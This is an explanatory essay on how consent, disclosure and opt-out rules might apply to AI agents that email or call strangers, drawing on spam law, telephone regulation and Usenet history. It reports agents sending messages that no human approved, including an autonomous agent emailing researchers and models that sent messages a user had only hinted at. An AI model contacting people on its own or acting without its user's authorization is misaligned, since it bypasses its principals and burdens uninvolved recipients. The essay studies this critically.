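# Rules for AI agents that contact strangers

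## Agents, strangers and unsolicited messages

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act through tools such as email, a web browser or a telephone line. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and gives it its goal and accounts. During 2025 and 2026, agents began writing to programmers, academics, journalists, charities and others who had no connection with the agents or their operators. Some messages offered a service for sale, and others asked a question or just thanked the recipient.

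The rules for unsolicited messages mostly took shape when a person chose the recipients and wrote the text. An AI agent can do both, so it is an open question which rules on consent, disclosure and refusal should apply when it does.

### From a goal to a sent message

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs a human. This general loop can lead to contact with strangers when the goal is open enough that writing to somebody looks like a way to advance it.

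Agents contact strangers in five steps. The operator gives the agent a goal, such as finding customers or raising money. The agent picks a person, usually by searching the public web for someone whose work or remarks fit the goal. It finds an address, perhaps on the person's website or in the public records of a software project. It writes a message based on what it has read. Then it sends the message, generally, though not always, through an account the operator provided. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) published an email whose sender described itself as an agent with $4.75, a rented server and 24 hours to reach $10. The sender said it had set up its own mail server.

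Recipients can sometimes work out how an agent found them. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, Jay, who makes a database program, describes leaving a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, in August 2026. The thread had more than a thousand comments. Two agents found his, read his product's website, located his address and emailed him. One of them ran on iLands, the agent platform behind the wave of email that Koebler (2026) reported the following month in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*.

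Gathering addresses by machine is an old practice. The US Congress complained about it in 2003, in the findings that open the CAN-SPAM Act, the federal spam law, now in the United States Code as *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022). More recently, AI agents have also begun to choose whom to contact and to write each person a different message.

### Who decided to write

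A human may have ordered the message, a human may have approved it, or the agent may have chosen it alone.

In *Laying it on thick*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) describes receiving promotional emails and inferring that they came from a prompt roughly like this: find 500 writers, bloggers and YouTubers, write each a customised email about my project, and send it from my account. Under such a prompt, a person decides to email strangers, and the agent chooses the recipients and writes the messages.

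When approval is required, the agent prepares a message but sends it only after a human agrees. In Anthropic's products, users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". For example, a user can let an agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

The clearest example of an agent choosing on its own to contact a stranger is an experiment by Alexander Yue, a Stanford student. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* describes how Yue built an agent in 306 lines of code, gave it memory, web access and a limited credit balance, and told it to decide for itself what to do. It turned to philosophy papers, then emailed the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin about one he had recently published. It also emailed researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nobody had asked for an email. Saying that the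 agent "chose" to send them describes only where in the process the decision was made. Yue warned against personifying such systems, and Shevlin agreed.

An agent-initiated message is one whose recipient, timing or content the agent chose, with no human approving that message. Yue's case clearly qualifies. The emails Sloan describes also qualify, though perhaps less obviously, if the person who ordered the campaign never looked at the individual texts. Human approval of something other than the message itself does not count. *When the Senders Are Machines* discusses an email from an agent presenting itself as a journalist, which stated that a human reviewed its decisions about publication. As Kgomo points out, that does not mean a human had approved the email.

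In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a user has ordered a message, partly because people give vague orders. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this in a simulated world of businesses and people. The test requests hinted at sending a message without authorising it, such as "see what Dana thinks" about a draft the user had not approved, and the agent was supposed to ask first. Three general-purpose models with basic instructions complied in 45%, 65% and 68% of runs. An assistant made by the researchers' own company complied in 93% of runs with safeguards that hold a message and ask the user, and in 91% without them. The general-purpose models had the same tools, so most of the assistant's advantage came from the other instructions and context the company had built around its own model. The company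 was testing its own product, which makes it a less than ideal source, but the general-purpose models' failures suggest that whether a user ordered a message is often a matter of interpretation.

Anthropic concedes that users sometimes tune out repeated approval prompts. Its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of its programming tool let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. People may well be more careful with email. The same study estimated that 73% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's public interface had a human in the loop "in some way", and that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude made those classifications, and they don't show how many emails a human read before they were sent.

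Some critics think an AI agent should never decide to contact a stranger, even if its messages are accurate and polite. After an agent sent the software engineer Rob Pike an unrequested thank-you note, the programmer Simon Willison argued in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025) that taking up a stranger's time has to remain a human decision.

### Three complaints and three kinds of rule

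An uninvolved person is someone who has no dealings with the agent or its operator and has not invited contact. A restaurant that takes bookings by email is involved when an agent writes to book a table. People who publish their address are harder to classify. Jay holds that a post on Hacker News invites conversation only on Hacker News, but admits that the boundary was blurry long before agents. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) draws a similar line in grading agents' misbehaviour. It rates outreach that the user directed and the recipient solicited as low in severity, and unsolicited requests for access as high.

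Uninvolved people have three complaints about unsolicited messages, each addressed by a different kind of rule. All three appear in findings in the United States Code. Recipients lose time opening, reviewing and discarding mail. Senders disguise where the mail comes from or mislead recipients about what is in it. Some senders offer no way to refuse further mail, or ignore the refusal.

Prior consent, or opt-in, addresses the complaint of being disturbed. It forbids contact until the recipient has agreed, and it is the only one of these rules that can prevent the first interruption. It also stops messages people would have been glad to get. A strict opt-in rule would have blocked the message Danjou describes in *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, in which an agent pitched a tool close to his own line of work. He found the exchange more useful than most human cold mail and asked the agent to write again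 in a few weeks.

Disclosure means telling the recipient that the sender is an AI and who runs it. This addresses the complaint of being deceived, but timing matters. Danjou learned that he was dealing with an agent, and who its operator was, only after he had replied. Disclosure also does little for someone who did not want the message. Both of Jay's correspondents volunteered that they were AI, which he counted in their favour, but he still had to read what they sent. He compares it to a recorded sales call, which is no more welcome for announcing that it is a recording. A written disclosure is also unproven, since anyone can type one. Verifiable identification adds technical proof, such as a cryptographic signature, of which agent or operator sent the message.

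When people complain that they can't make the messages stop, the remedy is an opt-out, a rule that allows contact until the recipient refuses it. To honour refusals, a sender needs to keep a suppression list, a record of people who have said no, and check it before sending each message. This is harder than it sounds with agents. Shevlin replied to Yue's agent, but according to Fast Company the agent couldn't read the reply, so it couldn't have read a request to stop either.

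An agent that receives a request to stop may not be bound by it. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companion software that contacts its own users unprompted, found that a user's "no" ranged from binding, where program code enforced a check or a waiting period, to advisory, where it was only an instruction in the model's prompt. In one assistant, a model first judges whether the reply counts as a refusal. Those users had installed the software and could presumably remove it, but a stranger has no such control. An opt-out also allows every new sender one message before the recipient can refuse, which is tolerable with a few dozen senders but much less so with a hundred thousand.

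### A worked example of shifted costs

Suppose an operator has an agent send 10,000 individually written messages at 2 cents each, for a total of $200. Two recipients each buy a $150 service, so the operator makes a $100 profit. If each recipient loses 30 seconds to the message, together they lose about 83 hours, worth about $2,083 at $25 an hour, or roughly twenty times the operator's profit. The campaign would break even for everyone combined only if each buyer valued the service at nearly $1,000 more than they paid for it.

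The operator has no reason to notice the $2,083 worth of recipients' time, because it never appears in the operator's accounts. The operator needs two sales to come out ahead, but would need sixteen if it also had to pay for that time.

If a person wrote the same 10,000 messages, spending five minutes on each at $25 an hour, the labour alone would cost about $20,800, and the campaign would need 139 sales to cover it. Nobody would do that in the hope of two customers. Jay thinks this natural limit has gone. Having to spend a few minutes on each pitch held down the number of pitches, even though it never guaranteed a good one.

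The result is sensitive to the figure of 30 seconds per recipient. If recipients spend less than about a second and a half each on average, say because a filter hides most of the messages, their combined loss falls below the operator's $100 and the campaign no longer destroys value. Kgomo observes that an irrelevant pitch is easy to reject, whereas a plausible diagnosis of one's own project takes evaluation. Better-aimed messages may therefore take more of each recipient's time, but they should also produce more sales, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

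The example leaves out some harms, such as those to other senders. Sloan complains that simulated personal mail makes it harder for sincere people to get a hearing for their own projects.

European Union legislators used similar reasoning in the *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002). Its recitals justify requiring prior consent for marketing by email and automatic calling machines on the ground that such messages are cheap to send and can burden the recipient. They accept that an opt-out system may be enough for person-to-person calls, which cost the sender more. An agent that writes individually to strangers gives each one the personal attention of a human caller at the low cost of an automatic machine.

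### Why commercial purpose matters in law

Most spam laws cover only commercial messages, roughly those whose main purpose is to advertise or sell something. Under the United States Code, an email is commercial if its "primary purpose" is commercial advertisement or promotion. The European Union's consent rule applies to direct marketing. Canada's definition, as published by Justice Canada, is wider and includes any message that has encouraging commercial activity as one of its purposes.

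In the United States the restriction has a constitutional reason, as *Jeremy Jaynes v. Commonwealth of Virginia* shows. On three days in July 2003, Jaynes sent more than 55,000 emails with falsified routing information to customers of the internet provider AOL, according to Justice Agee's 2008 opinion for the Virginia Supreme Court. The emails advertised products including a stock picker and a "History Eraser". A jury convicted Jaynes, and he received nine years in prison.

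The court nevertheless reversed the conviction. Jaynes's own mail was advertising, but he could argue that the statute also threatened other people's protected speech, since it covered all unsolicited bulk email. Kim (2008), in *Supreme Court of Virginia Invalidates Virginia’s Anti-Spam Statute As Overbroad*, writes that the essential flaw was the failure to limit the ban to commercial, defamatory or obscene content. The court also reasoned that falsifying the routing information was the only effective way to send email anonymously, and the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. The ruling concerned one state's statute, but an American rule requiring all senders of automated mail to identify themselves, whatever the subject, could well meet the same objection.

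A note of thanks or a question about a philosophy paper takes the recipient as long to read as an advertisement, but falls outside the commercial definitions. Agents also send messages with mixed purposes. The email that Schneier received discussed online identity checks, but the goal behind it was to earn a few dollars. The American test depends on the primary purpose of the message, and a link to a company's website does not by itself make an email commercial. Under the Canadian test, a secondary commercial purpose would be enough if a reader could reasonably infer it from the content, the links or the contact details.

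## Telephone rules for machine callers, 1991 to 2024

Most spam laws apply only to messages that sell something. American telephone law also depends on whether a person or a machine is speaking. Since the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, callers have generally needed prior consent to use a recording or an artificial voice, while a human salesperson could call anyone who had not refused.

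### Doorbells and mailboxes

American courts had already considered who should decide whether a stranger may make contact. Struthers, an industrial town in Ohio, banned ringing doorbells to hand out leaflets. Many residents worked nights and slept during the day, and burglars sometimes posed as canvassers. A local court fined a Jehovah's Witness $10 for delivering invitations to a religious meeting door to door.

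The US Supreme Court reversed the judgment against her in *Martin v. City of Struthers* (1943) because the town had made a decision that belonged to each householder. Its ordinance punished callers even when the resident welcomed the visit. The Court suggested that the town could instead punish callers who ignored a resident's request to stay away. Justice Black added that door-to-door distribution was "essential to the poorly financed causes of little people", which is still a good argument for keeping some cheap way to reach strangers.

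Complaints to the Postmaster General had risen from 50,000 to 250,000 a year when Congress passed a law in 1967 on sexual advertising by mail. It let anyone who received an advertisement they considered sexually provocative have the Post Office order the sender to stop writing to them and delete their address from its lists. In *Rowan v. U. S. Post Office Dept* (1970), mail-order businesses argued before the Supreme Court that the law violated their freedom of speech. Chief Justice Burger answered that a mailer's right to communicate "must stop at the mailbox of an unreceptive addressee".

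The Court also decided that an order should stop all further mail from that sender. If it stopped only similar advertisements, householders would have to keep inspecting their mail, and an official would have to judge what counted as similar. Householders' judgement was final, so they could use the law against a dry goods catalogue.

Both rulings let people refuse contact. A resident of Struthers could put up a sign refusing all canvassers in advance, while the 1967 postal law let people refuse only one sender at a time, after the first advertisement had arrived. American regulators tried both methods for sales calls.

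### Why Congress was stricter with machines

By 1991, machines that dialled numbers and played recordings were calling more than 7 million Americans a day, according to *Automated Telephone Consumer Protection Act* (1991), the Senate Commerce Committee's report on the bill that became the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Each machine could dial up to 1,000 numbers a day. More than 40 states had restricted unsolicited calls, but they had no power over calls from other states. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telephone regulator, had examined the problem in 1980 and 1986 and decided not to act.

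The committee thought recorded calls were a greater nuisance than calls from people. A recording could respond only in preprogrammed ways. It could fill an answering machine's tape, or keep the line busy after the recipient had hung up. The committee also objected that these calls did not "allow the caller to feel the frustration of the called party".

Some of these faults came from the equipment of the time, and the Act dealt with one by requiring machines to release the line within five seconds. Software can now hang up when asked. It can also hold a conversation, as Google showed in 2018 with Duplex, a system that phoned businesses to make bookings.

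The point about frustration has held up better. A human caller has to listen to annoyed people all day and may become more selective or quit, but the operator of an AI agent need not hear any of them. The committee attributed the rise in complaints partly to technology that had made automated calls cheaper, and such calls have become much cheaper since.

Industry groups such as the Direct Marketing Association did not oppose the restrictions, since their members used human callers. In *Statement Signing Telephone Consumer Protection Act*, President Bush (1991) said that his administration had opposed the bill as unnecessary regulation, but that he was signing it because the FCC would have ample authority to preserve legitimate business practices.

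The committee also expected objections under the First Amendment. It argued that the bill regulated the manner of speaking (an artificial or recorded voice) and the place (the home). The bill applied equally to commercial, political and charitable calls, and the committee treated this breadth as a strength because it meant the government was not favouring some subjects over others. Virginia's spam law, though, later failed in the Jaynes case partly because it covered more than commercial mail.

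That reasoning has held up fairly well. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants challenged the ban on robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice) to mobile phones. They pointed out that Congress had made an exception in 2015 for collecting debts owed to the government. The Supreme Court struck down the exception and kept the ban. Legislators who want to cover an AI agent's thank-you notes as well as its sales pitches may therefore do better to regulate the method of contact than the subject of the message.

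### Consent, identification and $500 a call

The Act, now in the U.S. Code under *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, requires a caller to have "prior express consent" before calling a mobile phone or home line with an artificial or prerecorded voice, except in emergencies and some exempted cases. The message must begin by identifying who is responsible for the call and must include a telephone number or address.

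A recipient can sue for $500 per violation without proving the amount of their loss, or for the actual loss if that is greater. If the caller broke the rules knowingly, the court can triple the award.

These damages can wipe out a sender's profit. If an operator averages one cent of profit per contact, as in the earlier example of 10,000 messages, one successful $500 claim for every 50,000 contacts would be enough. But this works only if recipients can identify the caller, and if the caller is within reach of a court and has money to pay.

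The FCC softened the consent rule when it put the Act into effect. Its *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (1992) exempted several kinds of recorded calls to homes, including non-commercial calls and calls from companies that already had a business relationship with the recipient. The FCC also decided that people who knowingly release their phone number have in effect agreed to calls at that number, unless they say otherwise. Having a number captured by a company through caller ID did not count as releasing it.

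The commenters who argued for this interpretation were thinking of people who give their number to a particular business. If the interpretation covered any number on a public web page, it would permit a great deal of contact by AI agents. Jay takes the much narrower view that a post on Hacker News invites conversation only on Hacker News.

The FCC's current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Delivery restrictions*, also let people withdraw consent in any reasonable way that expresses a refusal, and give the caller at most ten business days to comply. Someone who receives an automated text can reply with a set keyword such as "stop" or with any other words that a reasonable person would understand as a refusal. If the sender's system cannot receive replies, the sender must state this in each text and offer another way to refuse. These rules address the problem with Yue's agent, which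 wrote to a philosopher and could not read his answer, although they do not cover email.

### From company lists to a national registry

The 1991 Act let the FCC decide how people could refuse sales calls from humans. The FCC considered a national list of people who wanted no such calls, but rejected it in 1992. Estimates of the first year's cost ran from $20 million to $80 million, and nearly a fifth of telephone numbers changed every year, so the list would always be out of date. A national list would also have forced people to accept calls from all telemarketers or none.

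The FCC instead required every telemarketer to keep its own do-not-call list and banned sales calls before 8 a.m. and after 9 p.m. Opponents warned that people could not refuse a company's first call and that some telemarketers would ignore requests to stop.

By 2003, the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, had come to agree with the opponents that company lists did not work well. People had to repeat their request to every company that called. Many companies ignored the request, and people could not check whether a company had recorded it. Anyone who wanted to enforce it had to keep notes of who had called and when. The court that reviewed the new rules said that company lists in effect gave each company "one free chance" to call everybody.

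The two agencies therefore created the National Do Not Call Registry. A person adds a phone number once, and most companies must then stop making sales calls to it. Companies pay for access to the list, and the current rules require them to use a version no more than 31 days old. Charities and political callers are exempt, as are companies that have recently done business with the person.

People registered more than 50 million numbers with the do-not-call registry between late June and the end of September 2003 (FindLaw, 2003). A federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that the FTC lacked authority to create the registry, and Congress and the president granted that authority almost immediately. Then a judge in Denver held that the registry violated the First Amendment because it restricted commercial callers but not charities. *The Do-not-call List Controversy* compares the public reaction to what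 might have followed a ruling against Social Security and the Super Bowl.

In *Mainstream Marketing Services, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2004), the Tenth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed the Denver decision. American courts give commercial speech less protection than other speech, but to restrict it the government still has to show that it has a substantial interest, that the rule directly advances that interest, and that the rule is reasonably tailored to it. Privacy at home and protection from fraud were clearly substantial interests, so the case depended on whether the rule directly advanced them and was reasonably tailored to them.

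The telemarketers argued that a do-not-call registry with exceptions for charities and politicians could not do much for privacy. The judges disagreed, using the telemarketers' own figures. The average consumer had been getting 2.64 sales calls a week, so without the registry the people behind the 50 million registered numbers would receive about 6.85 billion calls a year. The judges considered blocking a large part of those calls a real benefit. The FTC had also found that commercial callers had more reason to deceive people than charities did, because charities want to win people over to a cause.

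In its tailoring analysis, the court gave the most weight to the fact that the registry stopped calls only to people who had asked for that. The court called this an "opt-in" program because people opted in to protection. For callers, it is an opt-out rule. Like a "no soliciting" sign on the front door, it lets a person refuse thousands of companies before any of them calls.

The telemarketers also suggested that people buy devices to block unwanted calls. The Tenth Circuit replied that this would make consumers pay for their own protection and push them into a technological arms race with the industry.

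### When calls became almost free

The registry worked well against companies that obeyed the law. In a Harris poll from early 2004, 92% of people who had signed up reported getting fewer telemarketing calls. By 2024 the registry held about 254 million numbers, according to the FTC's annual figures.

But complaints also grew. The FTC received about 7.1 million in fiscal year 2017, roughly 4.5 million of them about robocalls. Most recorded sales calls were already illegal without consent, even if the number was not on the registry.

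Internet telephony was a large part of the reason, because it cut the price of a call to a cent or less and let callers in other countries reach American phones while displaying any number they liked, a practice known as spoofing. Unlike companies with offices and reputations, fraudsters abroad had no good reason to consult the registry, and their victims usually could not find out whom to sue.

In 2017 and 2018, members of Congress introduced 13 bills against robocalls, most of which addressed spoofing, the use of false caller ID numbers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Consumers and Businesses from Fraudulent Robocalls* (2018). Spoofing with intent to defraud or cause harm had been illegal since 2010, but the ban was hard to enforce because phone companies had no reliable way to tell a false number from a real one.

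### Would an agent count as an autodialer?

The 1991 Act also requires consent for calls to mobile phones from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialer, even if a human speaks on the call. Courts have applied this rule to text messages too. The U.S. Code defines an autodialer as equipment with the capacity to store or produce phone numbers, "using a random or sequential number generator", and to call them.

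The Supreme Court interpreted that definition in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). Noah Duguid had never had a Facebook account, but he kept receiving texts from the company about attempts to log in to one, despite asking repeatedly for them to stop. Facebook's system had stored his number and was texting it automatically. Duguid argued that this made the system an autodialer, because the definition's reference to a number generator applied only to equipment that produces numbers.

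The Court ruled unanimously against Duguid. In an opinion by Justice Sotomayor, it held that the generator requirement applies to storing numbers as well as producing them. She pointed out that practically every smartphone would be an autodialer under Duguid's interpretation, because smartphones store numbers and can dial them automatically.

An AI agent that finds a person's number through research would therefore almost certainly not qualify as an autodialer, because it selects the number based on whose it is and doesn't use a random or sequential number generator. The best counterargument is that the definition covers equipment with the "capacity" to use such a generator, and an agent that can write and run code could build one in seconds. But a smartphone could run the same code, and in *ACA International v. FCC* (2018) a federal appeals court rejected an FCC interpretation broad enough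 to cover ordinary smartphones.

The definition fits the machines of 1991, which dialled numbers blindly. They reached hospitals and people with unlisted numbers, and sometimes tied up every line in a business. An agent that researches whom to contact avoids most of those harms, but it can still contact a very large number of people, which used to require blind dialling or a large staff.

The *Duguid* ruling did not affect the separate rule about artificial voices, so an agent that speaks on the phone still needs consent. But in *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023), the federal appeals court for the western states held that an ordinary text message does not contain a "voice". A text to a stranger may therefore fall outside both consent rules if the agent chooses its numbers by research and is not selling anything.

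### Signing calls with STIR/SHAKEN

STIR/SHAKEN is a pair of technical standards that lets phone companies vouch for the number a caller displays. Congress ordered the FCC to require it in a 2019 law, and the large phone companies had to adopt it on the internet-based parts of their networks by the end of June 2021. It works as follows:

1. A customer places a call, and the customer's phone company checks what it knows about the customer and the number on display.
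2. The company gives the call a grade. An A means that it knows the customer and has established the customer's right to use the number. A B means that it knows the customer but cannot vouch for the number. A C means only that it knows where the call entered its network, which is common with calls from abroad.
3. The company puts the grade, the two phone numbers and the time into a small digital record. It signs the record with a private cryptographic key and attaches it to the call.
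4. Other companies along the route pass the record on with the call.
5. The recipient's phone company looks up the signer's public certificate and uses it to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the record.
6. The recipient's phone company then decides what to do. It may mark the number as verified, label the call as likely spam, or block it.

The grade concerns the right to use a number, so a nuisance caller who bought one legitimately can get an A. The signature still helps trace calls because it identifies the phone company that let the call onto the network. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, phone companies may also block calls that their software identifies as unwanted, provided that the software takes caller authentication into account and customers can turn the blocking off.

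The evidence for the effect of call signing is mixed. Older equipment cannot carry the signature, and measurements by TransNexus, which sells call-authentication software, indicated that well under half of calls arrived with one in 2024. Some of the signed calls were robocalls, including some with an A, the highest rating. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion robocalls in 2021 and about 53 billion in 2024, though its figures include wanted calls such as pharmacy reminders.

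More encouragingly, complaints to the FTC fell from about 5 million in the 2021 fiscal year to about 2 million in 2024. A fall of that size probably reflects some real improvement, though people may also have grown tired of complaining. It is hard to know how much STIR/SHAKEN contributed, because phone companies were also blocking more calls and the authorities were pursuing the companies that carried illegal ones. In July 2022, for example, the FCC ordered phone companies to stop carrying calls from one large car-warranty operation, and it later reported that calls of this kind had fallen by 99%. In that case, cutting off the caller's access to the network seems to have reduced calls more than signatures alone could have.

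### AI voices and the New Hampshire calls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that sounded like President Biden urging them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician to make the recording with voice-cloning software. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put them on the network, had signed them with an A-level attestation, which certifies that the caller has the right to use the number displayed.

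The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, and Lingo paid $1 million to settle the case against it. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in 2025.

On February 8, 2024, less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the 1991 Act. The agency had begun an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023. The New Hampshire calls played a recording, so the Act's restrictions on prerecorded voices applied to them regardless of how Kramer had obtained the voice.

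In its ruling, the FCC refused to exempt technology claimed to be equivalent to a live person. This matters more for an agent that generates its speech during the call. Its operator could otherwise have argued that the agent resembles a human caller because it listens and answers, and that Congress had been worried about machines that could do neither. Since 2025, federal trial courts have been free to interpret the Act differently from the FCC.

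On the FCC's interpretation, the main rules for calling a stranger are roughly these:

| Type of call | Is consent needed before the first call? |
|---|---|
| AI voice to a mobile phone, for any purpose | Yes, and in writing for a sales call |
| AI voice to a home line, to sell something | Yes, in writing |
| AI voice to a home line, with no commercial purpose | No, for up to three calls in 30 days |
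| Human sales call | No, unless the number is on the national registry or the company's own do-not-call list |

A call with an AI voice must also begin by identifying the person or organisation responsible for it. Sales calls, and calls to homes under one of the exemptions, must then offer, within two seconds, an automated way to refuse further calls. The 2024 ruling did not require callers to say that the voice was AI.

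## Netiquette and the network's own rules, 1978 to 2004

The United States had no national law on unsolicited email until 2003. For the 25 years before that, users and network administrators made the rules and enforced them with complaints, closed accounts and software.

### An advertisement on the ARPANET

In May 1978, Gary Thuerk, a marketer at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), wanted to invite people on the US west coast to see a new computer. The ARPANET, the military research network that preceded the internet, had a printed directory of its users. Thuerk and a colleague had its west coast addresses typed in and addressed one email to all of them. Templeton's *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978* recounts that the mail program accepted only 320 addresses and the rest spilled into the body of the message.

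The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the ARPANET, phoned Thuerk's boss to complain. It also reminded users that the network was for official government business only.

Users disagreed about what Thuerk had done wrong. Jake Feinler, who ran the network's information centre, thought advertising was unfair to companies that had no access to the ARPANET. She urged users to support the ban, warning that managers would otherwise impose more annoying controls. Mark Crispin, a programmer at Stanford, would have welcomed a message about DEC's products with more technical detail and less of a sales pitch. Richard Stallman, who later founded the free software movement, said the message wouldn't have bothered him, but he took that back after seeing the enormous list of addresses at the top.

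Templeton thinks this reaction probably prevented a repeat for many years. It helped that the network was small and that the one agency controlling access to it knew how to reach a sender's boss.

### The green card postings

Usenet was a worldwide set of discussion groups, called newsgroups, hosted on servers that copied posts to one another. On April 12, 1994, the immigration lawyers Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel advertised their help with the US green card lottery in at least 5,500 newsgroups, according to History of Information. They posted a separate copy to every group, so people kept running into the ad. Cross-posting, which lists several groups on a single copy, would have shown it to each reader only once. The lawyers' only expense was their $30 monthly connection fee, according to a New York Times article quoted in *30th anniversary of spam?* (Greenspun, 2024).

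Internet Direct, the lawyers' internet provider, received more than 100 megabytes of email, much of it angry, and disabled their accounts. Its user agreement banned advertising without written consent, but the lawyers had never signed it and thought this gave them a loophole. They threatened to sue for $250,000 if the company blocked their mail, according to the notices to customers that Burk (1994) circulated in *Green Card Ad file (long!)*. A network administrator quoted in the same file said that another provider had cut Canter off for the same thing less than three months earlier.

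In *Green Card Ad incident*, Burk also repeated a "possibly apocryphal" story that the Arizona bar answered a complaint by saying the Usenet authorities should handle the matter, though Usenet had no such authorities. Tennessee's supreme court disbarred Canter in 1997, partly over the advertisement, but he later estimated that the postings had brought in $100,000 to $200,000 of business. Public anger had stopped Thuerk, whose employer wanted to sell computers to the people he had annoyed, but it had much less effect on two lawyers who were looking for customers elsewhere.

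### What the conduct guides asked of senders

Early users had learned the network's customs gradually by watching others, but by the mid-1990s there were too many newcomers for that. According to Route Fifty's *RFC 1855 is a great base netiquette policy for your agency* (1996), half of users had joined within the past year. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, therefore published a guide to good manners, RFC 1855.

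*Netiquette Guidelines* (Hambridge, 1995) told people to sign their mail with contact details, not to send strangers large amounts of unsolicited information, and to read a newsgroup for a month or two before posting. Its advice on "talk", a program that opened a live conversation on someone else's screen, was blunter: "never talk to strangers". Its main argument against email advertising was that the recipient paid about half the cost of delivery. Many people at the time paid for their connection by the minute.

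One of her rules fits recent AI agents well. She told users not to email requests for information to people whose names they had found in technical documents or on mailing lists, since most people did not have time to answer general questions. The rule covers polite questions as well as advertisements, so it is broader than most spam laws. Under a loose reading, it would have prohibited Yue's agent from writing to a philosopher about his paper.

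Four years later the IETF published RFC 2635, *DON'T SPEW* (Hambridge and Lunde, 1999), a guide devoted to spam. It estimated that a paper mailing in the United States cost about $1 per recipient, and a bulk email about a hundredth of a cent. Paper advertisers therefore paid for good mailing lists and removed people who were unlikely to buy, while bulk emailers had no reason to do so.

This argument is weaker against AI agents, because a low cost per message no longer implies that the sender chose recipients carelessly. The messages in the earlier worked example cost 2 cents each, a fiftieth as much as a paper mailing, yet the agent researches every recipient.

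Hambridge and Lunde also suggested that anyone tempted to send bulk messages ask whether the recipients had consented in advance, and what would happen if everybody did the same. The guide covered religious and political messages as well as advertisements, and its questions apply to well-targeted messages too. Hambridge and Lunde thought that personalizing a message with the recipient's real name usually made people more annoyed.

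They had little faith in opt-outs. In tests with new email accounts used for nothing else, asking a sender to remove the address led to a flood of spam in more than 80% of cases, usually from other senders. A reply confirmed that somebody was reading the account, which made the address more valuable. The tests are a good reason to doubt an opt-out rule that carries no penalty, but they are weaker evidence against one that a court will enforce.

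### Counting copies with the Breidbart Index

Users could not enforce either guide against a stranger's email. Usenet administrators had more power, because posts were public and every server could delete its own copies. But they needed a definition of spam that didn't depend on whether they liked the message.

Seth Breidbart supplied one. For each copy of a post, take the square root of the number of newsgroups it reaches, then add up the results:

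BI = √n₁ + √n₂ + … + √nₖ

Here k is the number of copies, and n₁ is the number of groups that received the first copy. *Current Usenet spam thresholds and guidelines* (Skirvin and Lewis, 1998) allowed volunteers to delete the posts once the score reached 20 within 45 days.

| What the sender posted | Score |
|---|---|
| 4 copies to 9 groups each | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| 9 copies to 4 groups each | 9 × 2 = 18 |
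| 4 copies to 25 groups each | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| 20 copies to 1 group each | 20 × 1 = 20 |
| 5,500 copies to 1 group each, as in the green card case | 5,500 × 1 = 5,500 |

In each of the first two examples, the message appears in groups 36 times, but the example with fewer copies scores lower. The square root favours cross-posting, which uses less network capacity and shows each reader the message only once.

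A post's content did not affect the score, even if it promoted a good cause. Rewording didn't help senders either, because Skirvin and Lewis counted posts as copies if they differed only in small changes for each group or if they advertised the same service. An AI agent that wrote a different pitch to every stranger would fail a test like this one if it was always selling the same thing.

People disagreed about the exact threshold for deletion. According to the *news.admin.net-abuse FAQ* (Southwick, 1996), a prominent volunteer known as Cancelmoose refused to name a figure because people would then post one copy fewer. Rahul Dhesi, an early supporter of deletion, wanted a limit of five copies in ten days.

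The index would be difficult to apply to email. Anyone who ran a Usenet server could count the copies, but an email's recipient can't tell whether it went to one person or ten thousand. Only the sender and the companies that carry the mail could know.

### Deleting other people's posts

Volunteers used cancel messages to delete spam. A cancel message is a request for servers to remove a specific post. Usenet's designers had intended it for people who regretted their own posts, but anyone could forge one in the author's name. In the 1995 guide, Hambridge told users, in capitals, not to cancel anyone else's posts.

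The volunteers cancelled messages anyway, under their own rules. According to *Cancel Messages* (Skirvin, 1999), a legitimate canceller had to include an email address and respond to complaints. Each cancel also had to carry a standard label so that administrators who disagreed with the practice could set their servers to ignore it. Some sites, including America Online, ignored all cancels.

Critics called this censorship and warned that it would spread from spam to unpopular opinions. The volunteers replied that they judged only volume, and that stopping someone from shouting through a megaphone at night isn't censorship. That was a good defence of their own rules, but other people could use the same tool without following them. Skirvin describes someone who deleted posts in sexual newsgroups, calling the posts "indecent filth". He also describes repeated deletions of posts containing the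 Church of Scientology's secret scriptures, which he blames on the church. Software errors did damage too. One faulty program cancelled everything from Netcom, a large internet provider.

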